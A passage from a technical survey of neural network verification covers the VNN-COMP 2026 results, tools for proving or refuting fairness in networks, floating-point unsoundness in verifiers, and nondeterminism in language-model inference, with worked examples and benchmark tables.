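Even simple properties have been awkward to write down. The competition's standard format, VNN-LIB, lists conditions on individual input and output numbers. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics fills a couple of thousand lines in the format's first version. That version also had no formal syntax and could refer to only one network at a time. People who proposed benchmarks worked around such limits by altering the network. For a benchmark about power grids, they built the sines and cosines of the electrical constraints into the network because the format could not express them.

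The VNN-LIB 2.0 format, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and strict types. It allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one property, so a user can compare two networks or two runs of the same network, as some fairness properties require. All 24 benchmarks in the competition's main track had a version in the new format.

CAISAR and Vehicle work at a higher level. CAISAR lets a user write one specification, link it to a file of examples and send it to any of nine verification tools. A user can specify, for example, that two networks must agree to within 0.125 on every valid input, which would be useful when a company replaces one model with another. If a verifier cannot express such a property, CAISAR builds part of the specification into the network it sends to that verifier.

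Vehicle addresses what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap, the difference between what a person wants to reason about and the numbers a network receives. For example, a system may encode "yes" and "no" as 1 and 0, and a verifier may then search values such as 0.97 that have no meaning. In Vehicle, the user includes the encoding in the specification. Vehicle can also pass a proved network property to Agda, a language for machine-checked proofs, where an engineer can use it in a proof about the whole system. For the invented car, the engineer could combine a proof that the network reports a person with a proof that the car brakes after such a report.

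These languages make it easier to state a requirement that somebody already understands, but they don't supply a missing one. In Cordeiro and colleagues' example for handwritten digits, the Vehicle specification defines an image as valid if every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, so random static also counts as valid.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP shows how much the algorithms have improved. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year and one withdrew. In 2026 there were 13 tools. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won every year from 2021 to 2026. Developers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months, with the AI coding assistant Claude Code doing most of the work.

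The main track contained 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 92%, and PyRAT came third with 79%. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool, solved 46%, so a good part of the track was not especially hard.

The results of α,β-CROWN on eight of the benchmarks show what lies behind the total:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | What the property requires | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
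|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Engineers' rules for collision advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Robustness, monotonic response and expected output ranges | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power-grid control | 4,000–680,000 | Electrical limits hold within a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box of sentence codes | 418 | 662 | 0 |
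| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 images | 138 million | Local robustness | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The overall share solved depends heavily on the mix of problems. The sentence classifier, one of the smallest networks, supplied almost a third of them. The number of parameters does not predict difficulty very well either. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allow only a single pixel to change.

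Wider regions are much harder to certify. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained specifically to make proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained with changes of 2/255 labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier certified 66.0%. For the same design trained with changes of 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

A proof's reliability depends on the tool that produced it, and eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong verdict. Wrong verdicts include both false proofs and counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. Agate gave 955, partly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. Vibecheck, PyRAT, Bright, NNV and n2v gave none. The scoring discourages guessing, since tools lose 150 points for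 a wrong verdict and earn 10 for a correct one.

False proofs are probably undercounted, because the organisers usually don't know the right verdict and accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. For example, SobolBox's developer states that its "holds" verdicts rest on sampling and are not sound, but the tool received credit for 115 proved properties on ACAS Xu and no penalties.

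Two benchmarks address this problem. Manino's logic puzzles have known answers, and SoundnessBench contains properties with hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN got its one wrong verdict on SoundnessBench. A more thorough remedy would have each verifier output a proof that a much simpler program can check. Marabou, an SMT-style verifier, already produces such proofs for several kinds of network, and the organisers say that requiring them is a long-term goal.

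### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain more complicated operations than ReLU, and verifiers have handled only small transformers. The two vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and three attention heads, the units that relate different parts of the input to each other. Their developers shrank the design and replaced one of its standard operations to make verification feasible. These two networks label only about 60% of test images correctly.

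On these networks, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 robustness properties. ACT reported proofs for all 200, which would be a remarkable advance if the proofs are correct. However, the benchmark excludes images for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go undetected. ACT also received seven penalties on another benchmark and three on ACAS Xu. It needs to be tested on problems with known answers before anyone relies on its result.

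The competition's only language benchmark is safeNLP. Its two tasks are recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine and recognising medical queries that need care. A separate language model turns each sentence into a vector. A small classifier with 128 hidden neurons then sorts the vectors, which have 30 dimensions in the benchmark. To build each property, the researchers reworded a sentence in ways that should keep its meaning and drew the smallest box that contains the resulting vectors. The verifier must show that the classifier gives every point in the box the same class.

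α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. The proofs cover the small classifier and leave out the language model that produced the vectors. If that model gives a dialect phrase the vector of an unrelated request, the phrase may lie outside every box, and the proofs do not apply to it.

Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger models. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 GB for its weights, before the verifier stores any bounds. They split the weights between two processors, which cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks and left the bounds unchanged. During branch and bound, however, most of the memory went to the adjustable slopes that the verifier keeps for each neuron, and their method does not split those.

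NeuralSAT's developers have begun work on GPT-style models with a method called ZonoGPT, but none of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves a model that writes text. Faster algorithms might one day let a verifier show that a large model's answer stays the same under small changes to its internal vectors, but somebody would still have to define Q by specifying which answers are true, fair or safe.

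### What a failed proof gives

Verification can be useful even when the proof fails, because the failure yields a concrete counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, without trusting the verifier, whereas confirming that none exists takes a long argument. In a 2026 benchmark named for monotonicity on the ACAS Xu networks, four tools found a counterexample to each of the 50 properties. Random testing might have missed some of these counterexamples.

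The reply holds only when a complete method finishes. If an incomplete method fails to prove the property, or a complete one runs out of time, the verdict is "unknown" and there is no counterexample to inspect. For the vision transformers, α,β-CROWN left 77 properties undecided.

A counterexample also shows only that the network violates the property somebody specified. In the two-input example, an engineer who knew that the correct label was negative would ask for a proof that f < 0. The verifier could return (1, 0.5), where f equals 1, but running the network once at that point would have revealed the same error. A robustness check on a picture of one of the 60 missed wheelchair users, with the correct label, would fail at the original picture, which the tester already had. The same check around a picture of one of the 140 wheelchair users whom the detector found could reveal a new error,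 a slightly altered picture in which the detector misses her. That single picture could not show a difference in miss rates between groups.

Some counterexamples are hard to interpret. Each of the 662 counterexamples in safeNLP is a list of 30 numbers, each within a set range, and there may be no sentence that produces that list. An ACAS Xu counterexample, by contrast, describes two aircraft with definite positions and speeds, so an engineer can judge whether the network's advice is dangerous.

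## Can bias be stated as a property and proved or refuted?

When a network works on records rather than images, engineers can state one kind of bias exactly. For example, a lender may represent each applicant as a row of values such as income, occupation and sex. It can then require that the network's decision stay the same when only the value for sex changes. Checking this means comparing the network's outputs with each other rather than with correct labels, so the lender doesn't have to know which applicants will repay.

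### Two copies of one network

Let p be the protected column and X the set of all permitted rows. Most of these verifiers check the simpler version of individual fairness, in which only a protected attribute changes:

$$\forall x,x'\in X:\quad \big(x_i=x'_i \text{ for all } i\neq p\big)\wedge\big(x_p\neq x'_p\big)\;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=f(x')$$

Local robustness covers only the neighbours of one fixed input, whereas here x can be any row in X. The verifier makes two copies of the network, gives them the same values in every column except p, and searches for a case in which one copy approves and the other refuses. If no such case exists, the property holds for everyone X can describe. Otherwise, the verifier returns a pair of people whom the network treats differently.

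*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) places a closely related fairness check in co-NP, a class of problems in which a violation, once found, is quick to confirm. Confirming a discriminatory pair takes two runs of the network.

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2023) gives an example from a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The paper's tool found two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and, according to the paper, differ only in race, yet the network gave them different predictions. This proves that race can change the network's prediction, but few 89-year-olds work such long hours, and the pair doesn't show how often race matters for anyone else.

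### How Fairify works

Giving the two-copy query straight to a solver rarely works. Biswas and Rajan allowed Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, 30 hours per network, and it settled only one of 25. Fairify makes the problem smaller in several steps:

1. It divides the permitted rows into boxes. One box for the income networks covers ages 80 to 89 and working weeks of 51 to 60 hours, with similar ranges for the other columns.
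2. Within a box, many neurons always output zero. Fairify finds some of them with interval bounds and asks the solver about each of the rest separately. Removing these neurons leaves the network's answers in that box unchanged. In the box with the two 89-year-olds, this step removed 86% of the neurons.
3. The solver then has 100 seconds to find a discriminatory pair in the box or prove that there is none.
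4. If it fails, Fairify also removes neurons that merely seem inactive, because they stayed at zero on 1,000 simulated inputs and passed a further check. The solver then gets another 100 seconds.

A proof from the last step applies to the reduced network, which may differ from the original on some inputs. Biswas and Rajan suggest that the company use the reduced network instead. The last step produced a verdict in about a fifth of the boxes where Fairify tried it.

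The 25 networks have between 10 and 318 neurons. Most came from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share models, and the others from earlier studies. Within 30 minutes per network, Fairify found a discriminatory pair in 19 of them. With more time and smaller boxes it found pairs in three more. Three networks remained undecided, and Fairify proved none of the 25 fair over its whole input space. (The paper counts the 22 as "verified", although every one of those verdicts was a violation.)

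Adding up the results of the 30-minute runs by dataset gives the following picture:

| Dataset and protected attribute | Networks | Boxes in total | Boxes tried | Proved fair | Pair found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing, age | 8 | 4,080 | 1,559 | 1,120 | 399 | 40 |
| German Credit, sex | 5 | 1,005 | 456 | 208 | 228 | 20 |
| Adult Census, race | 12 | 192,000 | 1,005 | 407 | 524 | 74 |

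Fairify tried only 1.5% of the boxes and gave a verdict on 96% of those. A proof for one box still has some use, because it shows a developer where the network is fair. Fairify proved 199 of the 201 boxes fair for one credit network, but only six for another.

### Bias that came from the data

Joining two copies of a network into one larger network lets a verifier built for single networks check fairness. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) do this in *DeepGemini*, giving both copies the same unprotected values but letting their protected values differ. They prove that the original network is fair exactly when the two copies always agree, and use the verifier Marabou to search for disagreements.

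Their experiment also tested whether the verdicts reflect bias in the training data. They used credit records and records for predicting reoffending, each in a fair and a biased version. Changing the protected attribute never changed the outcome in the fair versions, but it did for 20% of the records in the biased versions. They trained 60 small networks on each kind, with 40 to 120 hidden neurons, and asked narrow questions, such as whether race affects the prediction for women under 25.

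DeepGemini found discriminatory pairs in 54 of the 60 networks trained on biased data and in 17 of the 60 trained on fair data, so fair training data did not guarantee a fair network. It proved the other 49 networks fair for the question asked and never ran out of time. The questions covered only part of the input space, which probably helped the tool to finish. These results are good evidence that formal verification can detect bias learned from examples.

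### Larger networks and the share of people affected

Knowing how common discriminatory pairs are is more useful than knowing that one exists. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) calculates the share of inputs for which it can prove the network fair. It applies linear bounds to both copies of the network, splits a region of inputs only if the bounds don't show whether the region is fair, and adds up the regions it has proved fair.

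FairQuant found discriminatory pairs in all 32 networks that Kim and colleagues tried, including the 25 from Fairify. The largest network had 10,000 hidden neurons but only six input columns. In under two minutes, the tool proved that 97.6% of that network's inputs received equal treatment and that the other 2.4% did not. But on an income network with 13 input columns and only 128 hidden neurons, it left 81% of the inputs undecided.

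These percentages assume that every permitted row is equally common. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested networks from the Fairify and FairQuant studies on real records and on 100,000 random rows. In an income network, changing age altered the prediction for 21.6% of the real records but 3.7% of the random rows. In a bank marketing network, the figures were 1.1% of the real records and 6.7% of the random rows. The affected share of the input space can therefore be several times lower or higher than the affected share of the people a network serves.

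Ma and colleagues' own tool, ProF, adjusts a network's weights until it can prove fairness for 100 chosen records and all their variants. It succeeded in every setting they tried. Across the full datasets, where fairness was measured rather than proved, the average share of records affected by a change in one protected attribute fell from 10.6% to 0.4%, while accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points.

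*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) replaces Fairify's SMT queries with mixed-integer programs. Its tool found more discriminatory inputs than Fairify in 17 of 20 cases and certified two networks as fair. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts with untrained networks that Fairify can prove fair over the entire input space, and uses those proofs to support a guarantee for the trained networks. Network size remains a problem for some approaches. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) reports that its method is limited by the number of paths through a network and the computation needed to solve them.

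### Language models

A language model's input has no separate field for sex, but a tester can write two prompts that differ only in the sex of the person they mention. *Lumos* (2025) presents a language for specifying such checks and includes this comparison. It begins both prompts with the same randomly chosen text, which is likely to provoke a biased answer, and a judge decides whether the two answers differ in meaning. Earlier work used a trained classifier as the judge.

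The result is a statistical statement about prompts drawn in a particular way, so it does not cover every prompt. A judge that has learned the same bias as the model may also fail to flag a biased pair.

*COFT* (2026) instead changes how a model generates text. It creates a second version of each prompt that hides the protected attribute, then uses both versions to restrict and adjust the choice of each token (a word or part of a word). Its guarantee applies to individual tokens and assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that new prompts resemble those used to calibrate the method. The paper warns against treating this guarantee as total immunity from bias, especially when the kind of prompt changes. A guarantee for each token also doesn't establish that two complete answers are equally helpful.

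### Group fairness and assumed populations

To check group fairness, a verifier needs both the network and its operational profile, or an assumed substitute for that profile. It can then try to prove that the groups' approval rates differ by no more than a chosen margin.

In principle, the verifier can divide the inputs into regions, prove which regions get approval, and add up their probabilities for each group. Undecided regions leave a gap between the lowest and highest possible approval rates, and further splitting narrows it. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) applies branch and bound with linear bounds to such problems. It also introduces a benchmark based on income data that increases the number of input columns to find the point at which verifiers can no longer solve the problem. Xie and colleagues report that an earlier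 tool, FairSquare, could handle only networks with two hidden neurons.

Sampling avoids some of this work but weakens the guarantee. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021) learns a simpler probabilistic model from samples of the network's behaviour and checks that model rather than the network itself. The learned model probably approximates the network within stated margins. If the check fails, the method analyses which parts of the network contribute to the disparity, so that developers know what to adjust.

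### FANNet's "training bias"

*FANNet* (2019) also claims to analyse bias, but in a different sense. It uses model checking, a technique that explores the states a system can reach, to find how much noise a network tolerates. A later paper on the method, *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023), calls a network biased towards class A if many noise patterns leave inputs from A correctly classified but cause errors on inputs from B. It attributes this bias largely to training sets in which A is much more common.

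The original FANNet found that one trained network tolerated noise of up to 11% in either direction, and confirmed a bias in the network's training data. The later version runs up to 8,000 times faster and handles networks with about 80 times as many parameters.

If the invented pedestrian detector had separate classes for walkers and wheelchair users, this analysis might show that slight noise makes the detector misclassify wheelchair users but not walkers. Like DeepInspect, it could not compare the two groups if both were labelled "person". FANNet also needs correctly labelled inputs, whereas the two-copy query does not.

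### A lending model that passes

Suppose a lender's network has three inputs: income x in thousands, postcode p (0 for Northside, 1 for Southside) and group g (0 for group A, 1 for group B). Training produces

$$f(x,p,g)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-20)-10p+0\cdot g$$

and the lender approves a loan if f is above zero. Northside applicants therefore need an income above 20, and Southside applicants need one above 30. Since g has a weight of zero, changing it never changes the score. The individual-fairness query holds for every possible applicant, and the proof takes one line.

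Now suppose that 1,000 people from each group apply. Incomes are distributed identically in both groups and both postcodes: 20% of applicants earn 15, 40% earn 25 and 40% earn 35. The network approves 80% of Northside applicants and 40% of Southside applicants. The groups, however, live in different places:

| | Northside applicants | Southside applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 200 | 640 + 80 = 720 (72%) |
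| Group B | 200 | 800 | 160 + 320 = 480 (48%) |

Group B's approval rate is 24 percentage points lower even though its members earn the same. Postcode is a proxy, an input that carries information about the protected attribute. Deleting the group column wouldn't help, because it already has no effect on the network's output.

Xie and colleagues describe the property they verify as stronger than group fairness because it applies to every individual. But the lending model satisfies that property and still fails group fairness, so proving the property doesn't establish group fairness.

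An engineer who suspects postcode can write a better query. Biswas and Rajan's relaxed queries treat two people as similar even if they differ in a chosen unprotected column, such as marital status. Relaxing postcode in the same way would produce a counterexample: a Northside applicant from group A and a Southside applicant from group B who both earn 25 but score 5 and −5 respectively. But this depends on someone thinking of postcode, and in a real network a combination of occupation, employer and shopping habits might play the same role. Relaxing all of them could forbid the network from using information that the lender has good reason to consider.

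A group-fairness verifier could detect the disparity even if no one suspected postcode, but only if it had the right population. If the engineer assumed that half of each group lived in Northside, both groups would have an approval rate of 60%. The verifier would correctly prove that the rates were equal in the assumed population, although they differ in the real one. The same mistake could occur if the engineer used the real share of each group and each postcode but treated group and postcode as independent.

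### Wrong labels and competing definitions

The lending model may also have learned its postcode rule from faulty labels. Suppose the training labels record the decisions of loan officers who demanded higher incomes in Southside, although people there repay just as reliably as people elsewhere. The network reproduces those decisions perfectly. It unjustifiably refuses two Southside applicants who earn 25 and differ only in group, and the individual-fairness query accepts the result because both applicants received the same decision. Kim and colleagues say that in their example of a hiring network, a pair counts as fair whether both applicants succeed or both fail.

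Even with correct labels and a known population, an engineer may have to choose between definitions of fairness. Suppose the lender drops postcode and approves everyone who earns more than 30, which is 50% of group A but only 30% of group B. The network treats applicants with equal incomes equally, but it fails group fairness because the approval rates differ. If another 20% of group B earn between 25 and 30, lowering that group's limit to 25 would equalise the rates. A verifier would then report discrimination, because an applicant from group B who earns 27 would get a loan and an otherwise identical applicant from group A would not. A verifier can check either definition, but choosing between them is up to the lender or the law.

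Biswas and Rajan prefer individual fairness partly because group rates can hide discrimination that affects two groups equally. This is a good reason to check individual pairs, but the postcode example shows that checking pairs alone isn't enough.

### When the attribute is not a column

All the complete proofs above concern tabular data, and Biswas and Rajan say that images and natural language would need a different approach. The pedestrian detector receives pixel values, none of which represents wheelchair use, so there is no column to change. A company could train an image generator with a switch for wheelchair use and use a verifier to compare the two settings, but the proof would cover only the pictures the generator can make, as in the vehicle-distance benchmark.

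## Does non-deterministic computation defeat verification?

The proofs described so far treat a network as a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input. Running systems can depart from this in three ways. Rounding makes results depend on the order and precision of the arithmetic. Many language models choose their words at random. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs of the same training program can produce different networks.

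### The order of a sum

Computers store most of a network's values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. A 64-bit number keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ it can represent only even whole numbers. If a program adds 1 to 2⁵³, the computer rounds the result back to 2⁵³. The order of the operations therefore changes the answer:

$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad (2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1$$

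Numerical precision can change a result. In exact arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but evaluating it from left to right gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use such sums to show that a verifier can be sound about a network on paper and unsound about the same network in use. Let r(x) be the set of all outputs that the deployed program might produce for input x, given its hardware, precision and possible orders of operation. If a safe output is one that is not negative, a proof about the deployed network has to establish

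$$\forall x\in D:\ \forall z\in r(x):\ z\ge 0$$

where D contains only inputs that the machine can represent. Existing verifiers prove instead that f(x) ≥ 0, where f is the network in exact arithmetic.

Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding by rounding the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up. If a verifier computes the sum above by subtracting first, no rounding occurs, the interval is [1, 1], and the verifier correctly proves that the exact result is 1. But a deployed program that adds first still outputs 0. If the verifier follows the program's order, it gets [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] after the addition and [0, 2] after the subtraction, which includes both 0 and 1.

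Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on networks designed to expose this gap. Every verifier produced some proofs that failed when the same network ran at a different precision. The eight included β-CROWN, the basis for the competition winner α,β-CROWN. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round.

Interval methods become sound again if the deployed program uses a known, fixed precision and order of operations, and the verifier uses the same ones. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the worst one, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have known limits, as a promising alternative.

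This experiment shows that such failures are possible, but not how often they occur in networks not designed to cause them. Rounding can change a verdict only where the output is close to the limit. In the earlier two-input example, the true minimum over the region was 0.8, while rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic would be around a ten-millionth, so no order of operations could make that output negative. The same reasoning works for a large network only if its accumulated rounding error has a known bound.

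### Verifying the program instead

Cordeiro and colleagues see two ways to close the gap between the idealised network and the program that will run. Engineers can verify the program itself, or they can show that guarantees about the idealised network also hold for the program.

Often there is no single program to verify. ONNX, the file format that most verifiers read, stores a network's operations and weights but does not specify the order in which numbers are added. Its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence without a mathematical definition. Two programs can therefore both follow the file and give slightly different outputs.

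Software verifiers avoid this ambiguity because they work on C code, which specifies the order of operations and the number types. Manino and colleagues translated networks from earlier competitions into C and reran the known counterexamples, which still worked for 206 of the 208 properties with a reported violation. This suggests that rounding seldom removes a violation in ordinary networks, although the networks tested were small. Manino and colleagues couldn't recheck proofs that a property holds in the same way, so they had to trust the original verifiers.

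This precision limits the size of the problems that software verifiers can handle. As the benchmark results showed, they rarely reach a verdict on whole networks. Manino and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which such tools could not prove two methods of matrix multiplication equivalent for arrays larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

### A new rule for counterexamples

Rounding also causes disputes about counterexamples. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke the property's limits by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this enlarged the set of permitted inputs and so changed the property being checked. One tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the relaxed one, and both could count as correct.

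In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet its conditions exactly. They then ran the network on that input in a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software and ignored any output that the tool itself had reported. Suppose a violation requires an output of at least 1:

| Output in the reference run | Organisers' verdict | Effect on a rival tool's proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00002 | Correct, full points | The proof counts as wrong |
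| 0.99995 | Correct within tolerance (10⁻⁴), full points | None |
| 0.98 | Incorrect, 150 points lost | None |

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run is also a floating-point computation, and another version of the software might put a borderline case in a different row. Still, the rule makes the organisers' decisions reproducible. For an engineer with a single target device, a run on that device would be the better test, since it would show whether the violation occurs there.

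### Why language models vary at temperature zero

A language model gives every possible next token a score z. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

T is the temperature. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. At temperature zero the software takes the token with the highest score, so the output should be repeatable.

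Language model inference is often non-deterministic, even at temperature zero. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

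A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt, mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The programs that do the arithmetic split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this change can reverse their order, and every later token is then based on different text. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them even if the server would give the same outputs for the same set of requests. The variation is often attributed to the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor's many cores finish, but when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a processor, every result was identical.

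Changing the number or type of processors can have a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports the largest differences in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

### What repeatability costs

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds by default, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

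In *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34% on two of the three versions it tested. It also made random sampling repeatable, even above temperature zero. The user supplies a seed, a number from which the software generates the "random" noise, so the same prompt and seed always produce the same answer.

How much repeatable answers slow a server depends on the other requests it is handling. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of 11 requests in which only one needs a repeatable answer, but the whole batch has to use slower, batch-independent arithmetic, and total output falls by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the faster programs and controls the size of their batches, adding padding where necessary. This produced between 15% and 324% more output than batch-independent arithmetic, mainly when all requests needed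 repeatable answers.

Some server modes advertised as deterministic are only partly so. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) requires that two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for the random sampler get bit-for-bit identical scores at every position that both reach. It tested the deterministic modes of two widely used servers, vLLM and SGLang, while varying the batch, how the server divided up the prompt, and its reuse of earlier results. Three of the four configurations passed every test with one Llama model, but all four failed in every category with a Gemma model. These failures do not necessarily affect users, because a score can differ in its last bit without changing the text.

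Qin and colleagues then built a server with a machine-checked proof of repeatability, under stated assumptions about the compiler and other components. It passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but ran more slowly than the default modes of both servers. Conventional formal verification therefore worked on a language-model system, but the proof is about the serving software and would hold equally for a model with biased weights.

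### Networks that differ only by chance

Randomness in training does not weaken a proof about a finished network, because the network's weights are fixed. But the proof does not carry over to a retrained network, even one trained on the same data with the same program.

D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained networks that varied only in details such as the random seed and had nearly equal scores on ordinary test data. The networks differed much more on stress tests, which measure performance under particular conditions or on particular groups. Classifiers for eye disease varied on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, and classifiers for skin conditions varied across skin types.

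A training process is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently in use. Suppose the company trains its pedestrian detector twice. The first detector misses 98 people on foot and 60 wheelchair users, as before. The second misses 138 people on foot and 20 wheelchair users. Each misses 158 people out of 10,000, which is within the acceptance limit of 2%, so the limit gives the company no reason to prefer either. Which detector the company gets depends on chance only because nobody set a requirement for wheelchair users.

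In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh and colleagues (2023) later linked this variation to fairness. They traced most of it to the order of the training examples and found that performance on underrepresented groups was especially unstable. Changing the order for a single pass through the data could alter accuracy for different groups with little effect on overall accuracy.

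Engineers can also remove this randomness. LMSYS and the developers of the training software slime ran the same reinforcement-learning process twice on an 8-billion-parameter model and got identical training curves. This helps with debugging. A fixed seed would give the company the same pedestrian detector every time, but that detector could still be the one that misses 60 wheelchair users.

### Measuring bias in random outputs

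Testers can tell a bias between groups from noise even when outputs vary at random, because the bias is a difference between two rates. They can measure rates without predicting any single output, just as a casino can detect a loaded die without predicting any single throw.

Suppose a system fails for 30% of one group and 20% of another. A standard formula gives the number of cases needed per group for a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

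$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.3\cdot 0.7+0.2\cdot 0.8\big)}{(0.3-0.2)^2}\approx 290$$

The number is the same for a deterministic system. Let q(x) be the probability that the system fails on input x, and p the average of q over the group. If testers draw a new input for each run, the variance of a single result is

$$p(1-p)=\mathbb{E}\big[q(1-q)\big]+\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

The first term on the right is the variation between repeated runs on one input, and the second is the variation between inputs. In a deterministic system every q is 0 or 1, so the first term is zero and the second is the whole total. Random outputs change how the total is divided between the two terms, but not the total. About 290 different cases per group are enough whether or not the system is deterministic, although collecting that many may be difficult for a small group.

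Randomness does make individual fairness harder to test. For a deterministic network, one discriminatory pair is a counterexample. Suppose a language model refuses a loan in 30% of its answers to a prompt about a woman and in 20% of its answers to the same prompt about a man. If a tester samples one answer to each prompt, the two will differ 38% of the time. They would still differ 32% of the time if the model refused both at a rate of 20%, so a single differing pair is very weak evidence. The tester needs about 290 answers to each prompt to detect the difference or, if the decision is a single token, can read the two refusal probabilities directly.

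Setting the temperature to zero would make this test worse. The model's most probable answer is to approve in both cases, so it would approve both applicants every time and the test would find no difference. At a normal temperature, the model would still refuse the two applicants at different rates.

### Bugs that noisy evaluations missed

Noise delayed the discovery of real faults at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. All three were in the software and infrastructure around the models, not in what the models had learned.

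One bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. A second caused occasional Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. The third arose because some operations ran in 16-bit arithmetic and others in 32-bit. They could give different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped from consideration. When engineers fixed this mismatch and removed an older workaround, they exposed a compiler bug that gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes. Even using debugging tools changed its effects, so it is a good example of what Avižienis and colleagues call an elusive fault.

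Anthropic says that its evaluations missed the degradation users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and the symptoms varied across platforms in a way that did not suggest a single cause.

The sample-size formula shows why the routing bug would have been hard to detect from an overall score. Suppose a task succeeds 90% of the time on the right servers and 80% on the wrong ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall success falls from 90% to 89.92%, and detecting the change takes about 2.2 million runs before the bug and as many after it. With 16% misrouted, it takes about 5,900 in each period. But an engineer who already suspected the routing could compare the two kinds of server with about 200 runs on each. Most of the difficulty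 therefore comes from not knowing which requests to separate. A bias against a group that testers have not thought to measure is hard to detect for the same reason.

### A detector without randomness

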